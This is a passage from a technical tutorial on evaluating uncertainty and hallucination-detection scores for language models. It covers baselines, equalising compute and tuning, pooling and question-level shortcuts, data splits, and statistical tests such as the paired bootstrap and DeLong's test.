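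Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL, which uses the probability of a single answer, with five entropy scores that each used ten samples, on six models and three question sets. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, and the best sampling score, the text-only version of semantic entropy, had 0.707. G-NLL ranked first in 13 of 18 comparisons, but part of its lead depends on how answers were labelled as correct. On short answers, it beat the best sampling score by an average of 0.013 with word-overlap labels but only 0.005 with an LLM judge. One answer's probability therefore isn't clearly better than ten samples, but a paper can't show that sampling helped unless it includes G-NLL as a baseline.

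### The minimum set

Each baseline tests a simpler explanation for a new score's success.

| Baseline | Simpler explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Answer length | The new score mostly measures length. |
| Perplexity | Average token probability does as well. |
| G-NLL | The probability of one answer does as well, so extra samples are unnecessary. |
| Word overlap between samples | Comparing words does as well as comparing meanings. |
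| P(True) | Asking the model about its own answer does as well. |
| Semantic entropy | The standard way of comparing samples does as well as the new one. |
| Linear probe, if training is allowed | The gain comes from having correctness labels to learn from. |

The baselines should include both perplexity and G-NLL (sequence probability) because neither is reliably better. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested both on seven open models. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.776 and perplexity had 0.748. On one-sentence news summaries, perplexity did better, with 0.681 compared with 0.553 for sequence probability.

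Word overlap between samples uses the same arithmetic as ROUGE-L, but compares the model's answer with its own samples instead of with a reference:

$$U_{\text{overlap}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{ROUGE-L}(y, y^{(m)})$$

where $y$ is the answer and $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$ are the samples. Mittal and Mittal predicted before their test that this baseline would be statistically level with more complex scores. On TriviaQA it had an AUROC of 0.836 for a small Llama model, where semantic entropy had 0.691, and 0.873 for a small Qwen model, where semantic entropy had 0.892. But the Llama model gave only 12 right answers and the Qwen model 5, so almost any two scores would have come out level. The paper also describes the baseline as needing no sampling, although it uses five samples. It saves only the model that compares meanings.

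Where token probabilities aren't available, stated confidence can replace perplexity, G-NLL and P(True) as the cheap baseline.

### Answer length, and a worked comparison

*The Illusion of Progress* tested three baselines based on length: the length of one answer, the average length of several samples, and the standard deviation of their lengths. Only the first needs no extra samples. The table gives AUROCs calculated using an LLM judge's labels and averaged over three question sets, with five worked examples in the prompt. The sampling scores used ten samples in addition to the answer under test. The last four rows list baselines from the minimum set that the comparison omitted.

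| Score | Answers generated | Other needs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 1 | None | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 1 | Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length | 1 + 10 | None | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length | 1 + 10 | None | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore (how much the samples' activations vary) | 1 + 10 | Activations | 0.747 | 0.694 |
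| Semantic entropy | 1 + 10 | A model that compares meanings | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| G-NLL | 1 | Token probabilities | missing | missing |
| P(True) | 1, plus a short call | Token probabilities | missing | missing |
| Word overlap between samples | 1 + 10 | None | missing | missing |
| Linear probe | 1 | Activations and labelled answers | missing | missing |

If a paper tested only Mistral and reported only semantic entropy with ten samples (0.732) and perplexity with one answer (0.635), the lead of 0.097 would look like a strong case for sampling. Adding the length of that one answer as a baseline cuts the lead to 0.039, and giving the length baseline the same ten samples cuts it to 0.019. On Llama, perplexity with a single answer beats semantic entropy. The missing baselines could change the result again. A fair table would also give the tokens generated, the sampling temperature, the number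 of labelled answers used for tuning, and a confidence interval for each difference.

The paper's figures only partly support its description of length as matching or exceeding sophisticated scores such as semantic entropy. Semantic entropy had a higher average than every length baseline on both models. Across the six combinations of model and question set, average length beat it once and tied with it once. Length did rival some other scores. On Mistral, Eigenscore needed ten samples and access to activations to do as well as the length of one answer. Its correlation with length was 0.89 on that model, so it may have been measuring much the same thing.

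As the section on labelling showed, length looks much stronger with ROUGE labels than with an LLM judge's. With the exact check that Ye and colleagues used for function calls, length had an average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on the test set. Part of that variation must come from the tasks, because there is little reason for a wrong function call to be long. In free text, a model that lacks the answer may pad its response, so length can carry some information about errors. Length therefore belongs in the results table as a baseline, whichever labeller the tester uses.

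### One decoding pass against ten samples

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested an even cheaper idea. On a short factual question, the first word of the answer often commits the model to a particular name or date. They therefore look only at the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely candidates for that token, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy. As an uncertainty score, this is

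$$U_{\text{first}} = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{100}\tilde{p}_k \ln \tilde{p}_k}{\ln 100}$$

where $\tilde{p}_k$ is the rescaled probability of candidate $k$. If two candidates have a probability of 0.5 each, the score is $\ln 2 / \ln 100$, or 0.15. If one candidate has all the probability, it is zero.

Gabriel and Wang compared the first-token score with semantic agreement, the share of sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer. They used 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.820 for the first-token score and 0.793 for semantic agreement with ten samples. The first-token score had the higher AUROC in all six combinations of dataset and model, by between 0.003 and 0.067.

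They then ran paired tests. In each cell they drew 1,000 new sets of questions from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputed both AUROCs on each set. The lead was statistically significant in only three of the six cells, so they describe the score as "matching" semantic agreement instead of outperforming it. This wording is careful, since they could easily have headlined the average. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two scores are equal, but a tie is enough to justify using the one that takes an eleventh of the generation.

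Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that they didn't test sequence probability or P(True), so we can't tell from their results whether the first token's probability is especially useful or whether any probability from a single answer would have done as well. They also acknowledge that they didn't tune the sampling settings, and a temperature of 0.7 may have made semantic agreement perform worse than it could have.

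### Resources to equalise

The number of samples is the most visible resource, but tokens are a better unit because answers differ in length. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, counted the tokens that each kind of score needs. These are the averages per question for Qwen3.5-4B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts:

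| What the score uses | Tokens generated |
|---|---|
| Several complete answers | 195.9 |
| One complete answer | 19.4 |
| The beginning of one answer | 16.3 |
| The question alone | 0 |

Stopping early barely affected the proposed score, whose AUROC was 0.793 with the complete answer and 0.791 with only its beginning. But it reduces computation only when the system discards the answer. If the user is going to see the answer, the model has to generate all of it anyway, an average of 19.4 tokens, and computing a score from those tokens adds very little computation.

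Token counts also leave out the computation done by helper models. The score that generates no tokens still runs a separate model with two billion parameters on every question, and semantic entropy needs a model to compare meanings. Every score that uses a helper model should use the same one, and it should suit the task. When Ye and colleagues grouped function calls with the usual language model for comparing meanings, semantic entropy did much worse than when they checked whether the calls were identical. Keeping the usual model would therefore have weakened the baseline and made it easier for a new score to beat.

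Probes use both labelled answers and the model's internals. If a new score learns from 5,000 labelled answers, the linear probe should have the same 5,000 answers and the same activations. Labels used only to pick a layer or a cut-off count too. If the only baselines are untrained scores, the comparison mainly shows that labels are useful.

Temperature is easy to change and can determine which score performs best. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) varied it from 0.25 to 2 on questions about images, and most baselines did best near 1. Lower temperatures make samples more alike, which leaves less variation for sampling scores to measure. Cao and colleagues ran their sampling baselines at 0.5 and reported a temperature sweep only for their own score. In the function-calling test of Ye and colleagues, raising the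 temperature from 1 to 1.5, or the number of samples from 10 to 30, let semantic entropy match or slightly beat G-NLL on requests the models could fulfil, but it still did worse than G-NLL when the test included impossible requests.

The information in a score's prompt also affects its performance. The score that Cao and colleagues propose groups the sampled answers by meaning, lists the groups as options in a multiple-choice question, and uses the probability that the model gives to the option containing its original answer. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.832 for P(True), but their P(True) prompt included only one answer. Comparisons with a version of the new score that lists the samples without grouping them are more informative. On TriviaQA, this version reached 0.903, so about three quarters of the gain came from showing the model its other answers.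 On Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-32B, the ungrouped version did worse than P(True), at 0.741 against 0.785, so the entire gain there came from the grouping.

Effort is the hardest resource to equalise, but researchers can at least give each baseline as many tuning attempts as the new score. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes a reasonable procedure for its baselines, nine language models used to detect answers that a source text doesn't support. For each model, the researchers used training data to choose among four prompt templates and validation data, separate labelled examples reserved for such choices, to set the cut-off.

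### Tuning on the test set

Choosing settings on the test questions inflates the result even when all the settings are equally good, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. Suppose $k$ settings have the same true AUROC. If each measured AUROC has a standard error of $\sigma$ (roughly, the typical size of its chance error) and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the best one exceeds the truth on average by about

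$$m_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten settings and 2.24 for 49. With $\sigma$ = 0.02 and $\rho$ = 0.8, trying ten settings adds 0.014, as much as G-NLL's average lead over the best sampling score. Trying 49 adds 0.020.

Searches of that size are common. Zhu and colleagues tried 49 combinations of two settings for their score, and the best combination differed between datasets. They used validation data, so the search did not bias the test results. If researchers instead tune a new score this way on the test questions and run the baselines with default settings, they bias the comparison, even if unintentionally.

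The direction of a score is also a setting. A researcher may expect high values to mean errors, find an AUROC of 0.40, and reverse the sign to get 0.60. For a useless score, reporting the larger of $A$ and $1-A$ gives an average of about $0.5 + 0.8\sigma$, where

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_w+n_r+1}{12\,n_w n_r}}$$

Choosing a score's direction separately for each dataset guarantees that no AUROC falls below 0.5, so even a useless score will average more than 0.5. With 195 wrong answers and 5 right ones, as in Mittal and Mittal's Qwen test, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a useless score's AUROC is 0.13 before the direction is chosen, and its average would be 0.60 afterwards.

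Some scores reverse direction between models or datasets. Zhu and colleagues report one baseline with an AUROC of 0.373 for Gemma on questions about medical records. Reversing the score would have given 0.627, but a user without labels for those questions couldn't have known to do so. The direction should be set by the score's definition, or by validation data if the definition doesn't settle it, and then stay fixed for every test set.

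### When a costly score is worth its cost

An equal-resource comparison that limits every score to one answer can hide the benefit of a score designed to use several. A hospital might pay to sample ten extra answers if doing so caught more errors, and a system that takes a majority vote already samples several.

The remedy is to measure each score at several budgets and plot its AUROC against the tokens it uses. Cao and colleagues provide most of what such a curve needs, although they count samples instead of tokens. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

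| Extra samples | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | | | | | |
| Sequence probability | 0.776 | | | | |
| Semantic entropy | | 0.753 | 0.790 | 0.809 | 0.820 |
| Clustered self-assessment | | 0.839 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.851 |
| **TriviaQA** | | | | | |
| Sequence probability | 0.890 | | | | |
| Semantic entropy | | 0.768 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.868 |
| Clustered self-assessment | | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.931 |

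On Natural Questions, semantic entropy overtakes sequence probability at four samples and is 0.044 ahead at 16. On TriviaQA it is still behind at 16, so the extra samples give it no advantage there at these settings. The new score is ahead on both question sets with only two samples, and using 16 adds little. Its lead over semantic entropy on Natural Questions shrinks from 0.086 with two samples to 0.031 with 16, so a comparison at a single budget can favor one score even when both get equal resources.

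Ou and colleagues found clearer evidence for sampling. When Llama-3.2-1B reasoned before answering, counting the distinct meanings among its samples gave an AUROC of 0.81 on one benchmark, compared with 0.67 for sequence probability and 0.64 for perplexity. This is probably because most tokens in a reasoned answer belong to the reasoning, so the latter two scores reflect its wording more than the final answer. Samples of reasoning are also long, so the horizontal axis should show tokens.

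A score that needs more computation is worth using if its curve rises above the best low-computation score by more than chance would explain, on questions that nobody used for tuning and at a computing budget the user would accept. The plot should include the baselines that need the least computation at its left edge and show how much computation any helper model uses. Someone deciding whether to deploy the score can then compare this use of the extra tokens with others, such as sending the question to a stronger model.

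## Checking that the score responds to the answer and not to the question or dataset

A score can beat every baseline in the previous section without separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question. It may only reflect which questions are hard for the model. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. A score that gives every answer to the first question the same low value, and every answer to the second the same high value, has an AUROC of 0.9 over the twenty answers. Within each question, the AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores tie.

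Such a score would help decide which questions to refer to a person, because it picks out the question that the model nearly always gets wrong. It would not help choose the best of ten answers to the same question. Semantic entropy has this limit because it is designed to give one value per question.

Zhou and colleagues also built a system that uses both kinds of information. It used the model's certainty early in its answers to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and certainty near the end of each answer to weight that answer's vote. Accuracy averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a plain majority vote over 256 answers, and the system generated only 18% as many tokens. The reduction in tokens came from the first step, which only requires an estimate of how hard the question is. The benefit of weighting the votes varied between models.

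### How pooling can make a useless score look good

Recognising the dataset is an even cruder shortcut. Suppose a tester combines two datasets of 1,000 questions, with one answer to each question. The model gets 5% of the first dataset wrong and 60% of the second. The score is 0.1 for every answer in the first dataset and 0.9 for every answer in the second, so its AUROC is 0.5 within each. Together the datasets contain 650 wrong answers and 1,350 right ones, which makes 877,500 pairs:

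| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard dataset | Easy dataset | 600 × 950 = 570,000 | 1 |
| Either dataset | The same dataset | 50 × 950 + 600 × 400 = 287,500 | 1/2 |
| Easy dataset | Hard dataset | 50 × 400 = 20,000 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is (570,000 + 143,750) / 877,500 = 0.81. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

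$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group, $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC over those pairs, and $A_{\text{between}}$ is the AUROC over the rest. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.33, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 0.5 and $A_{\text{between}}$ is 0.97. The groups can be datasets or single questions. Many tests have only one answer per question, so $\lambda$ is zero when the groups are questions. The AUROC then compares only answers to different questions, and we can't tell from it whether the score would help choose between answers to the same question.

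Difficulty alone can produce a very high AUROC. Bulut took 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 mathematics problems, and predicted whether each was right from the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, only one other attempt was available. This prediction reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the problem or the solution. Published AUROCs for probes that predict the success of a model's reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95. A pooled AUROC of 0.87 is therefore not enough to rule out that a probe measures only difficulty. The comparison doesn't prove that the published probes do so, because Bulut's predictor had correctness labels for the problems in the test, and a probe normally doesn't.

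Bulut then tested one such probe by rebuilding a published design that uses a model's activations after only four tokens of reasoning. On 1,024 solutions to 128 problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849, close to the published figure. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496. A new probe, trained only on differences between attempts at the same problem, did little better on average, with a best result of 0.556. However, in three problems with few failures, right and wrong attempts already looked different in the first tokens. In two of the three, the failed attempts were much shorter, apparently because the model had skipped the reasoning.

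### A pooled result that mostly survives

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, show how pooling affects a good score. They trained a probe to find responses in RAGTruth that make claims their source texts don't support. A separate model processes the source text, question and response, and the probe uses that model's activations instead of those of the model that wrote the response. The probe therefore also works on responses from closed models such as GPT-4.

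The average of the probe's score and a text-based detector's output had an AUROC of 0.924 on 2,700 test responses from six models, whose error rates ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. When Rathmayr and colleagues computed the AUROC for each model separately, the average was 0.896. Pooling the responses added 0.028 because a score can raise the pooled AUROC by recognising which responses came from weaker models. A score that ignored the text and gave each response its model's error rate would have had a pooled AUROC of about 0.72.

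The average of 0.896 may still be a little too high, because each model's AUROC pools RAGTruth's three tasks, whose error rates range from 17.8% to 64.3%. Averaging over tasks instead gives 0.901, but each task's AUROC pools the six models. Computing the AUROC for every combination of task and model would avoid both kinds of pooling, though the estimates for GPT-4 would be imprecise because it made only 42 errors over all three tasks. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881, when only responses of similar length were compared.

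### Within-question AUROC

If a score has to choose between answers, the tester can sample several answers to each question and compare only answers to the same one:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\sum_{j\ \text{right}}\left(\mathbf{1}[U_{qi} > U_{qj}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[U_{qi} = U_{qj}]\right)}{\sum_q n_{w,q}\,n_{r,q}}$$

Here $U_{qi}$ is the score of answer $i$ to question $q$, and $n_{w,q}$ and $n_{r,q}$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers to that question. Questions with only right or only wrong answers contribute no pairs. A question with five of each contributes 25 pairs, and a question with nine right and one wrong, or the reverse, contributes nine, so evenly split questions have more weight. Some researchers instead average the AUROCs of the individual questions, which weights the questions equally.

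The choice of weights can change the result noticeably. Zhou and colleagues sampled 512 answers per question from five reasoning models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Their main certainty score measures the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the answer. Its within-question AUROC was 0.583 with pairs weighted equally and 0.615 with questions weighted equally. Its AUROC was 0.801 for pairs of answers to different questions and 0.799 for all pairs pooled. With so many questions, only about 1% of the pairs came from the same question, so the pooled figure hardly depended on them.

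Some of that gap comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well average certainty ranked questions by the model's accuracy on them, on the same scale as AUROC. This measure fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. The remaining lead over 0.615 could be due to chance. Their finding that certainty is better at ranking questions than answers is therefore strongest for a mix of easy, hard and impossible questions, which a referral system would face.

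### Splitting the data by question

Probes and other trained scores have a further way to exploit the question. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers to each question. If a tester assigns 75% of all the answers to training at random, the chance that a given question ends up with answers in both the training and test data is

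$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.94$$

If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a detector can learn that answers to that question are usually wrong. It may even have trained on a nearly identical copy of a test answer. Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents this.

Sharma and colleagues tested three detectors trained on internal activations, using both kinds of split. HARP and ACT-ViT are earlier detectors, and LOTUS is their own, which compresses the activations with a low-rank decomposition before classifying them. These are AUROCs for answers by Qwen2.5-7B:

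| Detector | Natural Questions, split by question | Natural Questions, split by answer | TriviaQA, split by question | TriviaQA, split by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.677 | 0.810 | 0.888 | 0.925 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.791 | 0.829 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
| LOTUS | 0.793 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.941 |

Over two models and four datasets, splitting by answer raised the AUROC by 0.038 to 0.133 for HARP, 0.024 to 0.119 for LOTUS and 0.008 to 0.053 for ACT-ViT. These gains differ so much that the choice of split can change which detector scores highest. LOTUS and ACT-ViT are level on Natural Questions with a split by question, but LOTUS leads by 0.082 with a split by answer. On TriviaQA, their order reverses. Sharma and colleagues use the stricter split by question for their main results, although splitting by answer would have given their detector a higher AUROC. HARP's published code splits by answer,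 which a reader couldn't have guessed from the sizes of the training and test sets because they are nearly the same either way.

They also report within-question AUROC. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, HARP fell from 0.775 pooled to 0.678 within questions, and LOTUS from 0.878 to 0.821. On another dataset, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, HARP did slightly better within questions (0.827) than pooled (0.799), so pooling can also understate how well a score compares answers to the same question. The labels came from text-similarity measures with fixed cut-offs, so all of these figures may share some bias.

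### What the question alone gives away

Even when the training and test sets share no questions, a detector can learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several clues that a detector can use. A model may be weak in history and strong in science, and guessing will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right. An incomplete answer key can also create a clue. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a detector can learn to expect errors on questions of that form.

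To isolate these clues, Seo and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, to convert each question into a list of numbers. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The numbers contain no information about Llama-3-8B, and Sentence-BERT is too small to know many of the answers, so the classifier has to rely on the type of question. The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

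The highest figure was for ParaRel, a set of factual questions sorted by subject. Seo and colleagues then rearranged ParaRel so that no subject appeared in both the training and test data:

| Predictor of Llama-3-8B's errors | Subjects shared | Subjects kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Llama's token probabilities, with one-word answers | 0.692 | 0.731 |

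The probe lost about half of its advantage over chance, and the token probabilities, which had looked much worse, overtook it. Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's to estimate how much the probe draws on the model's own knowledge, which gives 0.062 with shared subjects and 0.128 with separate ones. The difference shows how far the probe beats the question-only baseline, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the model's own knowledge, because AUROCs aren't additive and the two predictors may rely on some of the same information.

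A score can also legitimately use information from the question. If a company's users keep asking about the same subjects, it helps to know that the model is weak in one of them. The benefit disappears when the subjects change, and a test on the same subjects won't reveal that.

### Detectors outside their training data

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shortcut in RAGTruth. The paper examined ReDeEP, a detector that estimates how much a response draws on the supplied text and how much on the model's stored knowledge. ReDeEP's published AUROC for Llama-2-7B was 0.733. One of the three tasks in RAGTruth is to turn structured data into prose, and 82% of Llama's test responses to it contained errors, compared with about 35% for each of the other two. Flagging every response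 to that task, and no others, gives an AUROC of 0.712.

When Dubanowska and colleagues ran ReDeEP on each task separately, its AUROC was 0.64 for answering questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for structured data, which is worse than chance. Simple linear probes reached 0.69, 0.64 and 0.66 on the same tasks. The probes' figures are for the best-performing layer, which favours them somewhat. However, the more elaborate detectors showed no consistent advantage over the probes on other models and datasets either.

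Detectors did even worse when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another. Five detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues had trained or tuned on RAGTruth had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The linear probe, one of the five, had an AUROC of 0.51. ReDeEP needs no training labels to compute its score, but it has settings to tune. On a third dataset, Dolly, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

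Probes can work on new data. Those that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on RAGTruth had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on the question-answering part of another dataset, HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. But success on HaluEval is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT was instructed to write its wrong answers, and they may differ in style from the right ones.

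### Benchmarks whose input contains the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describe a more serious problem with how they and others have used HaluEval and three other datasets. The model's input includes both a right and a wrong answer, so a detector that uses the model's activations can pick up differences between the two texts. Measuring word similarity between answers and references, without a language model, gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. This control needs the reference answer, so nobody could deploy it as a detector. In a more direct test, the model wrote its own answers, and the AUROC of DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu had designed themselves, fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

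Hussain and Kantarcioglu's broader conclusion, that most detectors are near chance once the problem is removed, needs more caution. They write that every method they tested on RAGTruth scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth with probes alone. A likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses, 400 of them for training, and fitted up to 49,164 features. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and reduced the activations to 512 features. A near-chance result from such a small training set is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

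### The controls, in order

1. Build a question-only baseline. Embed each question with a small text model, train a logistic regression to predict wrong answers, and compute its AUROC on questions it hasn't seen. A score that can't beat it hasn't been shown to use anything about the answer. Before training anything, read a few complete inputs to make sure that they don't contain labelled or paired answers.
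2. Build a dataset-only baseline. Give every answer the error rate of its dataset and compute the pooled AUROC. Do the same for task types, and for the models that wrote the answers if there are several. This takes minutes and would have exposed the problem with ReDeEP's result.
3. Report the AUROC for each dataset, with its number of wrong answers, before any average. Split a dataset further if its parts have very different error rates. Turning these figures into one ranking is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.
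4. Split the data by question. Keep all the answers to a question together, along with paraphrases of it and other questions about the same source text. If the score will be used to choose between answers, sample about ten per question, and report within-question AUROC and the number of questions that had both right and wrong answers.
5. Leave one dataset out of training altogether. Fix the layer, the settings and the direction of the score without it, then test on it once, and repeat with each dataset in turn. Run an untrained score such as perplexity on the same data, because a drop for both may only mean that the new questions are harder to judge. A threshold needs its own check on new data, even when the AUROC holds up.

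## Deciding whether a difference between two scores is real

Suppose a new score has an AUROC of 0.80 and a baseline has 0.75 on the same 200 answers. Another 200 questions would give different figures, and the baseline might have the higher AUROC. Before concluding the new score is better, a tester has to work out how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

### How precise one AUROC is

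An AUROC from a test is an estimate of the figure that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. Its 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. A common approximation for the standard error, the Hanley–McNeil formula, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_r}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, and $n_w$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers. $Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers both score higher than one right answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one wrong answer scores higher than two right ones. The usual approximations are $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

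Take 200 questions with 188 wrong answers, 12 right ones and an AUROC of 0.80. Then $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711, and

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 187 \times 0.0267 + 11 \times 0.0711}{188 \times 12}} = \sqrt{\frac{5.93}{2256}} = 0.051$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90. The test contains 2,256 pairs of answers, but they all involve the same 12 right answers. If one of those 12 happens to have a very high uncertainty score, nearly all of its 188 pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUROC drops by up to 1/12, or about 0.08.

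The precision therefore depends mainly on the rarer class. These are the formula's results for an AUROC of 0.80:

| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 5 | 0.076 | ±0.15 |
| 188 | 12 | 0.051 | ±0.10 |
| 1,988 | 12 | 0.048 | ±0.09 |
| 28 | 511 | 0.051 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.031 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | ±0.02 |

Adding 1,800 wrong answers to the example barely improves precision. A test of 200 questions split evenly between right and wrong answers is much more precise than one of 2,000 with only 12 right answers. The fourth row has the numbers for GPT-4.1 on the 539 single-answer questions of *Why Don't You Know?*, which give no more precision than a test of 200 questions.

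The approximations for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume that the two groups of scores follow particular distributions, so the formula is best for planning a test. Once the scores are available, the methods below use them directly.

### Comparing two scores on the same answers

Many papers give each score its own interval and call two scores tied if the intervals overlap. This is the wrong test. Two scores computed on the same answers share much of their luck, since an unusually easy set of questions raises both AUROCs, and shared luck cancels out in the difference. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is

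$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

Suppose the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their separate 95% intervals, 0.74 to 0.86 and 0.69 to 0.81, overlap a lot. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is only 0.019. The gap of 0.05 is then 2.6 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.09. The difference is statistically significant because this interval excludes zero. With no correlation, the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. We therefore can't tell from overlapping intervals alone whether a difference is significant, although intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference.

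The paired bootstrap measures the difference without any formula:

1. Compute both AUROCs on the full test and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed. Each drawn question brings its answer, its correctness label and both uncertainty scores.
3. Recompute both AUROCs on the drawn questions, and subtract.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 2,000 times.
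5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

If a question has several answers, all of them should be included whenever the question is drawn. The same procedure works for PRR, AUPRC or any other measure. Gabriel and Wang used it to compare their first-token score with repeated sampling.

DeLong's test, published in 1988, replaces the random draws with a calculation. For each wrong answer, it computes the share of right answers that score lower, and for each right answer, the share of wrong answers that score higher. Ties count as half. It does this for both scores, then subtracts one score's shares from the other's, answer by answer. The example below uses score A from the section on measurement, which gives the right answers 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Score C gives the same right answers 0.1, 0.2,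 0.5 and 0.6, and the same wrong ones 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9.

| Answer | Score A | Score C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 1 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Wrong 2 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Wrong 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Right 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average difference is 1/6 among the wrong answers and also 1/6 among the right ones, which is the gap between the two AUROCs (10/12 and 8/12). Its standard error comes from how much the differences vary:

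$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{s_r^2}{n_r}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.021}{3} + \frac{0.111}{4}} = 0.19$$

where $s_w^2$ and $s_r^2$ are the sample variances of the differences among wrong and right answers. The gap of 0.17 is 0.9 standard errors, well short of 1.96. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have given a standard error of 0.32, so pairing removed about 40% of the noise.

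DeLong's test gives the same result every time and takes almost no computation, but it applies only to AUROC, and its standard version assumes the answers are independent. With several answers per question, bootstrapping over questions is safer.

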